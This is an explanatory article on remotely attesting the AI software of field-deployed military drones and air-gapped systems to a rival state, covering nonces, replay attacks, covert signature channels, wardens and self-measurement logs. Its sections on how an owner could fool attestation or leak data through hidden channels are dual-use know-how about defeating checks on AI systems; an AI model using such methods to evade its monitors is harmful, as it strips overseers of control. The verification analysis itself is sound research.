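# Attesting air-gapped and field-deployed military AI systems to a foreign verifier

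## What does remote attestation prove, and why does it normally need a live link?

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a device sends signed evidence of its software to a distant party, who checks the evidence before deciding whether to trust the device. A company might use it to keep an infected laptop off the office network, and a hospital might use it to decide which machines may receive patient records. It could in principle also serve arms control. Suppose a state has disclosed the AI model that controls its armed drones: the program, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the settings that limit when a drone may fire. A rival reads the disclosure and asks for proof that the drones in service run that model. The owner state, which operates the drones, must then convince a foreign verifier, meaning the rival or a body acting for it.

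No known treaty uses remote attestation. Engineers developed it for commercial computing, and its use between rival states exists only in design proposals. Commercial devices normally have a live connection to the verifier, but military ones often don't. Classified computers usually sit behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside, and drones and vehicles spend long periods out of contact.

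### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. If one bit of the file changes, the string changes, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) uses these properties as the basis of a scheme for checking a ban on autonomous weapons. Hashes also let two parties who each hold a copy of a very large model confirm that the copies match by comparing 32 bytes.

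Working backwards is impossible only when nobody can guess the input. Take a settings file whose one unknown is a five-digit number. An outsider who has the hash can try all 100,000 candidates in about a second and see which one fits. A commitment closes this gap. The owner state picks a long random number r, called a salt, joins it to the data m, and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". Without r, an outsider cannot test guesses at m. When the owner state later reveals r and m, anyone can recompute c, and the owner state cannot swap in different data, because finding a second input with the same hash is beyond any computer. A commitment therefore fixes hidden data now so that others can check it later.

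A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. A device with corrupted measuring code will still produce valid signatures on false statements.

In attestation, the message is a measurement, which is a hash of the software, model weights and settings on a device at a given moment. The verifier compares it with a reference value, the hash that the disclosed software should produce. The foreign verifier in the drone case can compute the reference value itself if the owner state has handed over the exact files. It can't do so from a description of the model, however detailed. If the owner state hands over only a hash, the verifier can establish that every drone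 runs the same software, but it doesn't learn what that software is.

The verifier also has to trust whatever takes the measurement on the drone. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain for this. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, which is informational and not a standard but gives the field a common vocabulary. In its example, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, and that program measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure an application. On a drone, the last link would be the AI model. Nothing measures the first link, so somebody has to vouch for it. This link is the root of trust, the hardware and key that must behave correctly for all the other evidence to be reliable. Whether two rival states could agree on such hardware is a separate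 problem.

### One exchange, step by step

Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, a review of the literature, break the common protocol into four steps. For a single drone they would run like this:

1. The foreign verifier generates a random number N, long enough that nobody could predict it. Engineers call such a number a nonce.
2. The verifier sends N to the drone.
3. The measuring code on the drone hashes the software, weights and settings to get the measurement M, signs N and M together, and returns both with the signature.
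4. The verifier confirms that the signature is valid under the drone's public key, that it covers the N just sent, and that M equals the reference value.

If the checks pass, the verifier knows that the holder of the drone's key signed a statement matching the disclosed model, and did so after the verifier sent N. If the verifier sends the challenge at 12:00:00 and receives the answer at 12:00:03, the signature is at most three seconds old. This assurance that the evidence is recent, and not a replayed old record, is called freshness.

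Without N, the owner state could reuse an old answer. On Monday it loads the disclosed model, requests an attestation from its own drone and keeps the signed answer. On Tuesday it loads a different model. When the foreign verifier requests an attestation on Wednesday, the owner state sends Monday's answer. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the verifier cannot tell that the model has changed. Banks and colleagues describe the same attack on small networked devices, where an intruder collects a good answer before infecting the device. Including N in the signed message lets the verifier detect the reuse, because Monday's answer contains the wrong number. N must also be unpredictable, because an owner who could predict Wednesday's number could collect the right signature on Monday.

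The nonce dates the signature, however, and the measurement may be older. A device can store values from the moment it started up and sign them much later. Birkholz and colleagues give a test that allows for this, which in words reads:

(time of checking − time N was sent) + (time of signing − time of measuring) < the verifier's limit

The first bracket is measured on the verifier's clock and the second on the device's clock, so the two clocks need not agree. But the verifier has to trust the device's figure for the second bracket. If a drone measured itself at take-off six hours ago and answers the verifier within three seconds, its evidence is six hours old, and the verifier can learn that from the drone's report only if the measuring code reports the age accurately.

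The verifier also needs to know which drone answered. *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024) describes a system that lets people query the smart devices around them, but it leaves open an attack in which someone relays the question to a distant device and passes back that device's answer. An owner state could similarly keep one compliant drone in a hangar to answer for a whole fleet. Giving each drone its own key helps only if nobody can move the key to another airframe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof verification processors for AI chips and suggests "more speculatively" that drones could carry them. It says that ensuring nobody swaps the chip out in a conflict is a very difficult problem.

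### Who plays which part

Birkholz and colleagues divide the parties to an attestation into roles, according to what each one produces and uses. They had manufacturers, network operators and customers in mind, but the roles also fit the drone case fairly well.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The drone |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The foreign verifier |
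| Relying Party | Uses the result to make a decision | The rival government |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device measures and signs correctly | The chip maker, or a body both states accept |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected values | The owner state, through its disclosure |

The evidence can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the party that needs an answer, which forwards it to a verifier. If one party fills both roles, as a rival state probably would, the evidence goes straight to the verifier. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier once, receives a signed result, and shows that result to others later.

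A passport for a drone would show only what an inspection found on the day. An inspectorate that both states accept could check each drone at its base and issue a result valid for thirty days. The owner state would show this result to the rival on request, so the rival would never handle the drone's own evidence. But a technician could load another model an hour after the inspection. Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to accept a result once it no longer counts as fresh, and they list an unreachable verifier among the ways the passport model fails. A drone that leaves base with a new thirty-day passport and stays away for six weeks has no valid proof for the last twelve days.

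### What the live link does

The device must have signed after the verifier generated the challenge number and before the answer arrived. Over a live link, that interval is a few seconds, so the owner state has almost no time to load the disclosed model, have the device measure it and sign, and then load something else. If couriers carry the number in and the answer out, the cryptography is the same, but the interval grows to days and the owner state has enough time to do this.

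Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to date evidence, each with a weaker guarantee. A device can sign a timestamp from its own clock without receiving any message, but then the verifier has to trust the clock, and many chips have no clock in their protected areas. A distributor can instead broadcast a new identifier at regular intervals for devices to include in their evidence. A drone that can receive but not transmit could use such a broadcast. Monday's identifier proves that the drone signed no earlier than Monday. But if the evidence reaches the verifier on Friday, the drone may have signed it that morning, after the owner state restored the disclosed model. Devices can also measure themselves on a schedule and store the results for collection, but then the verifier has to trust the device's clock and key.

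### Assumptions that fail between rival states

Air-gapped computers and weapons in the field both lack a live link, for different reasons. A classified data centre stays in one place, has steady power and employs people who could answer a challenge in seconds, but a security rule forbids data from entering or leaving, and attestation requires both. This lack of contact is permanent, so everyone can plan around it. A drone may already exchange radio messages with its operators, but it loses contact because of distance, jamming, or orders to keep silent because a transmission can give away its position. An enemy may also destroy it before it reports anything. Nobody can predict when contact will fail or for how long.

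That difference affects how a verifier should interpret a missing response. Banks and colleagues note that most protocols treat a device that fails to respond as compromised, and they concede that this is too crude for a hospital or a nuclear reactor. It is even less suitable for a drone on a mission, where silence is normal. A verifier that counted every missed response as a violation would constantly accuse an honest owner state, but excusing them all would let a dishonest owner avoid detection by not responding. Requiring the drone to stay in contact is not a solution either. Altmann rejects real-time monitoring of the battlefield because it would be too intrusive, could impede military action and would give an enemy ways to gain information useful in combat.

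Attestation also assumes that the device's owner trusts the verifier. Evidence describes the inside of a machine, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing which devices run weak firmware versions helps an attacker choose targets. They suggest that a device ask the verifier to attest its own software before sending anything sensitive. This protects a bank against an impostor, but it does much less for a state that owns the device, because the legitimate verifier is its adversary.

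The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that the owner will not tamper with the device. Banks and colleagues list five kinds of attacker, from someone far away who plants malware to someone who captures the device and alters its hardware. They report that most protocols disregard attackers with physical access, because a protocol alone cannot stop them. A state that owns the drone is the strongest attacker on that list, since it has lawful possession, a laboratory and years to work. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must be unable to extract the keys, and that a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises while distrusting identical machines that belong to others. Bagayatkar and colleagues built a working prototype, but its defences exclude the extraction of secrets through side channels (clues such as power use), induced hardware faults, changes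 to read-only memory, and attacks that hijack a running program without changing the stored software. Experiments of this kind are good evidence that attestation catches malware when the device's owner wants it caught, but weak evidence that it catches an owner who wants to cheat.

Even if every assumption holds, a valid attestation identifies the software on a device but does not prove how the model will behave in use, what inputs it receives, or whether other systems, or people with other orders, command the same forces.

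### The official position

In 2021, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The Commission, an advisory body set up by Congress, judged that states had no feasible way to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous or that it lacked a given capability. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because exposure would endanger their systems. The Commission gave this as one of its reasons for opposing a global ban. But it also urged the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop verification technology, and suggested that weapons could keep records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check when they suspected a violation.

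The Commission was judging a harder claim than the one attestation supports. Showing that a drone cannot attack on its own requires someone to understand its code, whereas a hash is enough to show that it runs a known file. An owner state that has already disclosed its model has also given up much of the secrecy that the Commission expected states to defend. Even so, Altmann, who quotes the Commission's verdict and disputes it, concedes that an owner could upload a modified version soon after any inspection of the software. He therefore proposes checking after each attack whether a human controlled it, instead of trying to confirm in advance that the weapon cannot attack autonomously.

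More recent research has extended what can be verified, but limits remain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds workable approaches to verifying AI agreements, including special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It sees much less promise in detailed rules for mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons, which it says face "severe political challenges".

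Governments have so far made promises without ways to check them. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts and points out that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation) rather than arms control.

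Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and disagreed about AI rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is far narrower. At the end of the month, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Attesting a drone's software would help to verify either version only if the disclosed software blocked firing without a human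 command. Even then, the verifier would have to find out separately who or what had sent the command.

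## What could a rival learn or do through a channel opened for attestation?

Attestation sends data out of the owner state's military system and usually lets a challenge number in, so the owner state has to ask what else could travel by the same route. The same question has come up in nuclear arms control for decades, because inspectors need facts about a weapon whose owner wants to keep nearly everything about it secret.

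### Two demands on the same equipment

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes two tests that treaty monitoring equipment has to pass. In certification, the host (the state under inspection) satisfies itself that the equipment will not release secrets. In authentication, the monitoring party satisfies itself that the equipment reports the true state of the inspected item. For a drone or a classified data centre, the owner state would certify the equipment and the foreign verifier would authenticate it.

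It is fairly easy to protect the host's secrets or to convince the monitoring party, but doing both is hard because the measures for one work against the other. A device that emits nothing protects the host, and a device that the monitoring party built and that reports everything convinces the monitoring party. When engineers measure a nuclear warhead, they surround the instruments with an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the raw readings inside. The barrier also keeps the monitoring party from seeing anything that would confirm the host's declaration. The usual compromise is to release a single yes or no, such as whether the quantity of material exceeds an agreed threshold, but the monitoring party then has to trust the equipment that derived that answer from the readings.

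Each side also wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because the host may worry that the monitoring party has planted a transmitter, and the monitoring party may worry that the host has rigged the answer. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose solving this with random selection. The two sides design the equipment together and rule out "black boxes", parts that one side does not fully understand. The host certifies several identical copies. The monitoring party then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle.

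Some arithmetic shows how much this buys. Suppose the host certifies ten copies and has secretly rigged three. The monitoring party picks one for use and two for dismantling. The host gets away with it only if the copy in use is rigged and both dismantled copies are clean:

3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 17.5%

The host has the best chance of success if it rigs three copies, but it then runs a 53% risk that the monitoring party takes home a rigged copy. These figures assume that dismantling always exposes the rigging and that nobody swaps a copy between selection and use. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood", and they consider only states that want the agreement to succeed. Their equipment would also be easier to protect than an attestation chip, because it is used for one visit with both sides present, whereas a chip on a drone would spend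 years in the owner state's hands.

### Counting missiles without finding them

The best-known case of equipment that seemed to meet both demands but didn't comes from the Cold War. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the USSR count its land-based nuclear Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, discovered the problem and recounts the episode in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998).

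*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the plan, which the press called the missile shell game. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers would be unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. A Soviet first strike would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos, which planners thought impractical.

The Soviet Union would want proof that the field held no more than 100 missiles. Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package, which would detect whether a missile was present, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. The Soviet Union would need signatures that it could check and that the United States could not forge, since forgery would let the United States report full silos as empty. The United States would need to know that nothing except the one bit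 got out.

Ten more bits would have ruined the plan, because ten bits can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. A list of the 100 full silos would take 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, and with it a first strike would need to hit only 100 targets instead of 1,000. Moving the missiles again would not have restored the secret, because the sensors stayed where they were. If each sensor had its own signing key, it would have had to leak its address only once for Moscow to learn from every later honest report whether that silo was full.

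Accounts of the scheme differ. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from a US defence information centre, describes the plan that the Carter administration adopted as 200 MX missiles moving among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Simmons's figures may come from an earlier proposal. Identifying one of 4,600 shelters takes thirteen bits instead of ten, so the danger would have been much the same.

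The United States never used the shell game. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty relied on sampling. The Soviets could name twenty silos, and the Americans would take the covers off so the Soviets could look inside by satellite.

### How two ciphers can carry one message

A covert channel is a hidden way of sending information inside or alongside permitted messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how one can exist even when the host reads every message before it leaves.

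He starts from a system he calls authentication without secrecy, which Sandia had studied for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The sensor encrypts its messages with a secret key. The host holds a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them. The host decrypts each message, checks that it contains only the agreed information, and passes it on. The receiver in the other country knows the message is genuine because it contains an agreed pattern that only the holder of the secret key could have put there.

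In Simmons's example the information is 48 bits long and the agreed pattern is 16 zeros, which makes 64 bits in all. Anyone who sends a random 64-bit block, hoping that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros, succeeds with probability

2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536

So the host can read everything and forge almost nothing, and both sides appear to have what they need.

Now suppose the sensor secretly holds two encryption keys. Each turns the same message into a different cipher (the scrambled text), but the host's key decrypts both ciphers to the same correct message. The sensor uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the cipher, finds the message it expected and forwards the cipher. The receiver also decrypts it, then re-encrypts the message with each of the two keys to see which one reproduces the cipher, and so learns the hidden bit. The host's check correctly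 confirms the message but misses the bit, because the bit is carried by the choice of cipher.

In this version, hiding information makes messages easier to forge. Two ciphers are acceptable for every message instead of one, which doubles a forger's chance of success to 1 in 32,768. Each further hidden bit doubles it again, so hiding ten bits would raise it to 1 in 64. Simmons then found that digital signatures can hide information without making forgery easier. Many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures, and a dishonest signer can send hidden information by choosing among them. He concluded that several schemes could carry as much information covertly as openly.

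The capacity has since grown. Simmons recalls that at first only a couple of bits would fit in a message, but by 1998 a couple of hundred would fit in the most popular signatures. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) puts the hidden capacity of the current US standard for quantum-resistant signatures in the kilobytes. A position on the Earth's surface, accurate to a square metre, takes about 49 bits, so one kilobyte could hold about 160 drone positions.

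How much this threatens an owner state depends on who made the signing chip. If the owner state built it, the state has no reason to smuggle its own secrets to a rival, though a spy on the design team might. But a foreign verifier has little reason to trust a chip that the owner state built alone. If the verifier supplies the chip or helps design it, the owner state faces the same risk the Americans faced in 1978.

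### Closing the hidden channels

One defence is to use a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature. The signer then cannot choose between signatures, and the owner state can confirm this by checking that the signature is valid. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives RSA as an example.

If the scheme does need random numbers, the owner state can scramble them on the way out. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed this for treaty observation posts, which a host country might suspect of spying. An "active warden" between the post and the outside world alters each message enough to destroy hidden information while leaving the proof of authenticity intact. The host country can fill this role and is well suited to it, because the warden's only duty is not to help with leaks, and leaks would hurt the host.

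Cryptographers later generalised the idea. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) showed how to add such a filter, which they call a reverse firewall, to any protocol, so that even a tampered machine cannot use the protocol to leak secrets to an eavesdropper. *True2F* (2018) applies the method to the small security tokens people use to log in to websites. The browser re-randomises every signature from the token, so a token with a backdoor cannot use its signatures to give away its keys. These results come from computer security, and no state has used the method to check a rival's weapons. Practical designs are also difficult. Niot (2025), in *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world*, points to recent work on the obstacles and adopts a weaker goal for secure connections, which no longer requires preventing every leak.

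A warden can clean a signature of hidden data because the random part is separate from the message, but other data are harder to clean. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* explains that when hidden information is mixed in with natural noise, a warden who adds noise can only slow the leak. For example, the last digit of a temperature reading can easily hide data because nobody can say what it should have been. An owner state should therefore keep sensor readings, free text and overly precise timestamps out of the evidence.

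A device can also leak information through the timing of its answers, even when the messages themselves reveal nothing secret. For example, it could answer after 40 milliseconds to signal a 0 and after 60 to signal a 1. The owner state can stop this by holding every answer and releasing it on a fixed schedule. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for monitoring AI data centres, similarly has the owner re-time the output of its hashing device.

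No filter can stop a device from breaking down on purpose. Desmedt counts this as one bit, and not a truly hidden one, since the warden can see that the device has stopped. But the timing of the failure also carries information. By failing at a chosen point in a series of 1,000 scheduled answers, a device can signal one of 1,000 values, which is enough to identify a silo. Such a failure would attract attention in a data centre but would be much easier to overlook in a drone, because drones fail often.

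### What comes in

Any system that reads a rival's messages gives the rival a chance to attack it, because a flaw in the program that reads them can let the sender take control of the computer. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes one such use of malicious software against a military-related target. Stuxnet, a US and Israeli virus, infected the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz and destroyed about 1,000 of the 4,700 centrifuges. By most accounts, it crossed the plant's air gap on removable media.

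Events in 2026 give owners less reason to trust code because it is old. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider with no password take control of a server. Researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that operators around the world took sites offline while they prepared the fixes, and that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. TWiT.tv's podcast recap, *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026), dates the weakness to 2012 and says people had thought it unexploitable until AI showed otherwise. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team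 of maintainers already knew of the bug.

Security specialists still disagree about how serious the emergency was. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the field overreacted, and Popular AI notes that the shutdowns were precautions, not evidence that the sites had been hacked. For an owner state, the worrying part is that the code still contained a way in after fourteen years, although anyone could read it and it ran on a large share of the world's servers. The state's own engineers have probably also set aside bugs that they consider harmless.

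An attestation interface can be far smaller than PHP, though. It needs to accept a 32-byte number and reject everything else, which takes a short program that experts and AI systems can examine line by line. MacArthur and colleagues list minimal functionality as a design principle for the same reason. By keeping the program this small, the owner state can probably make the interface itself safe enough.

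Disclosed code is harder to protect. Once the foreign verifier has the exact files, it can use its own AI to search them for flaws for months without contacting the owner state, and it would have no reason to report what it found. If a flaw were in the code that processes camera images or radio signals, anyone who knew of it and could put the right image or signal in front of the drone could exploit it in battle, even after the attestation channel was closed. The owner state can run the same search first and repair what it finds, but the rival could still exploit any serious flaw the owner state missed.

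Even a 32-byte number could do harm if the rival had tampered with the device that receives it. The verifier chooses the number, so it could agree in advance that one value means "shut down". The owner state would see only random-looking digits. Desmedt's paper contains a remedy, in which neither side controls the final challenge. For a drone, with a gateway computer belonging to the owner state standing between the drone and the verifier, it would work like this:

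1. The gateway picks a random number F and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
2. The verifier picks its own random number E and sends it to the gateway.
3. The gateway computes G = E ⊕ F, gives G to the drone as the challenge, and reveals F to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks F against the commitment, computes G for itself, and confirms that the drone's signature covers G.

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result is random if either input is. The verifier picks E without knowing F, so it cannot steer G towards a secret command. The gateway has committed to F before it sees E, so it cannot steer G back to an old challenge it already has an answer to. The verifier can still be sure that the answer is fresh, and the owner state no longer has to pass a number chosen by a rival to its weapons.

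### What a rival learns from honest evidence

By 1988 Simmons regarded the problem of trustworthy data as solved. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a way to chain authentication channels so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody has to keep any of the data secret from anyone. That works for seismic readings from a test ban sensor, which both sides have agreed everyone may see. But a rival can learn a good deal from attestation records, even when every device reports accurately and every signature is valid.

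Suppose that 340 drones send a signed report every week. If each drone has its own key, the rival can count the keys and so learn the size of the fleet. It may not even need all the reports. When the owner state numbers its drones in sequence, a handful of them is enough for an estimate. If the rival sees k serial numbers and the highest is m, a standard estimate of the total is

m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

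If a rival sees five drones and the highest serial number among them is 300, it would estimate that there are 359 in total. Allied statisticians used this kind of reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. Random serial numbers would prevent this estimate, but the rival could still count the drones it sees.

A report's route can give away the drone's base, and a radio transmission can give away the drone itself. The pattern of reports shows when forces are active. If 60 drones that normally report on Mondays all go silent in the same week, the rival may conclude that an operation is under way. Records of engagements would add more detail about what the forces were doing.

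Software updates are a particular problem because the owner state cannot make them secretly. Any change to the software changes the measurement, so the owner state has to give the verifier a new reference value or appear to be cheating. Suppose most of the fleet switches from version A to version B within two days. The speed suggests an urgent repair. If the rival has the files for both versions, it can compare them to see what changed and find the flaw in version A. Attackers already study commercial updates this way. The rival will also learn from the weekly reports which drones still run version A.

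Hashes can also give away settings that the owner state never disclosed. Imagine that it has handed over the program and weights but kept back a short settings file with three values:

- the maximum firing range, from 50 metres to 10 kilometres in steps of 50 metres (200 possibilities)
- the confidence that the model needs before it marks a target, from 50% to 99% in whole numbers (50 possibilities)
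- the time an operator has to cancel an attack, from 0 to 60 seconds (61 possibilities)

That makes 200 × 50 × 61 = 610,000 possible files. If the drone reports an unsalted hash of the settings file, the rival can hash them all on a laptop in about a second. The matching file reveals all three values, and if the range is 6,150 metres, the rival's commanders know how far away to stay.

A salt stops the guessing, but the owner state must decide whether to reuse it. If the drone keeps the same salt, the commitment changes only when somebody edits the file, so the verifier can confirm that the settings haven't changed, but it can also see the day they do. If the drone uses a new salt for every report, the verifier learns nothing about the settings, including whether they have changed.

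The owner state could hide most of these patterns by collecting the reports itself and releasing a single monthly statement that all its drones matched the reference value. Like the information barrier's yes-or-no answer, this raises the difficulty MacArthur and colleagues describe, because the verifier would have to trust whatever compiled the statement. The evidence could also be up to a month old.

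### Comparing the channels

The owner state can limit its exposure by choosing how evidence travels. One option is a one-way link, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction. An example is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way network | Challenge numbers, and anything else that the interface will accept | Signed evidence within seconds | Attack through the interface; covert signals in signatures and timing; the rival can watch activity as it happens |
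| One-way link outward | Nothing | Signed evidence on a schedule | Covert signals can still leave; with no challenge number, the verifier has to trust the device's clock |
| Hand-carried media | Challenge numbers, and whatever else is on the drive | Signed evidence, often days later | Malicious software on the drive; covert data in the returned files; the owner state has time to change the software before answering |
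| Visiting inspector | People, their instruments and challenge numbers | Signed evidence, and whatever the inspectors see and remember | Hidden functions in the instruments; secrets visible on site; the owner state can prepare for the visit |

The two-way network is the best of these options for the verifier, because it gives fresh answers on request, but it is the worst for the owner state. The one-way link removes the danger of intrusion but does not prevent leaks, so it still needs a warden on the outgoing side. The verifier also cannot send a challenge number over it, which rules out the simplest proof that a report is recent.

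A hand-carried USB drive holds billions of bytes, far more than the 32 a challenge needs. An operator could instead type the challenge from a sheet of paper, as 64 letters and digits, so no foreign electronics would have to touch the system. The system could print its answer as a barcode, which the owner state can check before handing it over. Sending the challenge by courier still gives the owner state days to swap the software. An inspector who brings the challenge in person and waits by the printer can cut that to minutes, but the owner state then has to let a rival's representative into the building.

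## Can a system record its own state while no verifier can reach it?

A drone that is out of contact can still measure its own software, store the results and report them when it returns. A self-measurement log is a series of timed measurements that a device makes on its own. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) introduced the idea for small unattended devices such as sensors. Earlier schemes measured a device only when a verifier requested it, so they missed malware that had left before the request.

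### What goes into the log

Each record in ERASMUS has three parts:

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)))

- t is the time on the device's clock.
- H(mem_t) is the measurement, a hash of the device's memory at time t.
- MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)) is a message authentication code, a short tag that the device calculates from the time and the hash with a secret key K. The verifier also holds K, so it can recalculate the tag and check that it matches.

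Only the protected measuring code can read K. The records are stored in ordinary memory, where malware can delete or alter them but cannot write valid replacements. The verifier will notice the damage when it next collects the log.

Two intervals determine what the log is worth. The measurement interval, T_M, is the time between two self-measurements, and the collection interval, T_C, is the time between two occasions when the verifier collects them. A device with room for n records overwrites the oldest when it runs out of space, so the verifier gets every record only if

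T_C ≤ n · T_M

Suppose a drone measures itself every hour and the verifier collects the log every 30 days. Each record takes 72 bytes (8 for the time, 32 for the hash and 32 for the tag), so the 720 records take about 52 KB. If the drone has room for only 720 records and comes back on day 40, it will have overwritten the first ten days. A full year of hourly records would take only about 630 KB, so there is little reason to limit the log to 30 days.

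A shorter T_M leaves less time for a change to go unrecorded, and a shorter T_C means the verifier learns of the change sooner. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied periodic measurement in roadside equipment that changes traffic signals for emergency vehicles. They point out that a "trusted" status means the equipment was trustworthy at some moment within the last interval, not necessarily that it is trustworthy now. In their tests, lengthening the interval across its permitted range did about as much harm as making the equipment's decisions five times slower.

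Collecting the log takes the device almost no time. Carpent and colleagues found that a 1 GHz development board took 0.015 milliseconds to read out and send stored records, against 285.6 milliseconds to measure 10 MB of memory. Between rival states, it probably matters more that the device needs no challenge number. The owner state can therefore copy the log itself and pass it on, even over a one-way link, without letting anything from the rival enter the drone.

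### The cost of pausing a weapon

In the simplest version of ERASMUS, the device does nothing else while it measures itself, which is a problem for a drone that needs its processor to stay in the air. Carpent and colleagues report that measuring 10 KB took about 7 seconds on an 8 MHz device, and they call it inappropriate to make a time-sensitive device unavailable for that long.

Drones that run AI models have much faster processors, but they also have much more to measure. The 1 GHz board hashed about 35 MB a second, and the time grew in proportion to the amount of memory. At that speed, a model with one billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 29 seconds, and an 8 GB model nearly four minutes. Newer processors hash considerably faster, so these are cautious estimates. Twenty-nine seconds is less than 1% of an hour, so the total load is small, but it comes in one block, and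 a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers more than 550 metres in that time.

The measurement also can't simply run in small pieces between other tasks. If the device hashes the first half of its memory and then lets other software run, malware in the second half can move into the first and escape detection. The hardware could instead block all changes to the weights until the hash is finished. A model does not normally change its weights in use, so it could probably keep running during the hash, although nobody appears to have tested this on a weapon.

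Carpent and colleagues offer partial remedies. A device that knows when its urgent tasks occur can measure itself at other times. It can also abandon a measurement when something urgent comes up and retake it before a longer window ends. With a normal interval of one hour and a two-hour window, measurements may be up to two hours apart. But malware could abandon every measurement and report urgent work as the reason, so the verifier needs outside information to judge each excuse. A foreign verifier would rarely have it. The owner state could say that a drone skipped its measurements because it was in combat, but would be unlikely to supply the details that could confirm this.

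### Exposing missing records

If a device measures itself exactly on the hour, the verifier can detect a deleted record from the gap in the schedule. If the rules allow skipped measurements, a gap may only mean that a measurement was skipped. Including a counter in each record helps, because a skipped measurement uses no number. If record 411 is followed by record 413, somebody has removed record 412. The counter must only increase, and it must keep its value when the device loses power.

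A hash chain ties the records together. Many computers already contain a suitable part, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's measurement registers. It can only reset a register or extend it, and Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the rule for extending:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

where the digest is the hash being added. Applied to a log, the chain value after record i is C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ M_i). If someone alters, removes or moves record 412, then C_412 comes out differently, and so does every value after it. A verifier who has the correct C_720 can check all 720 records against those 32 bytes.

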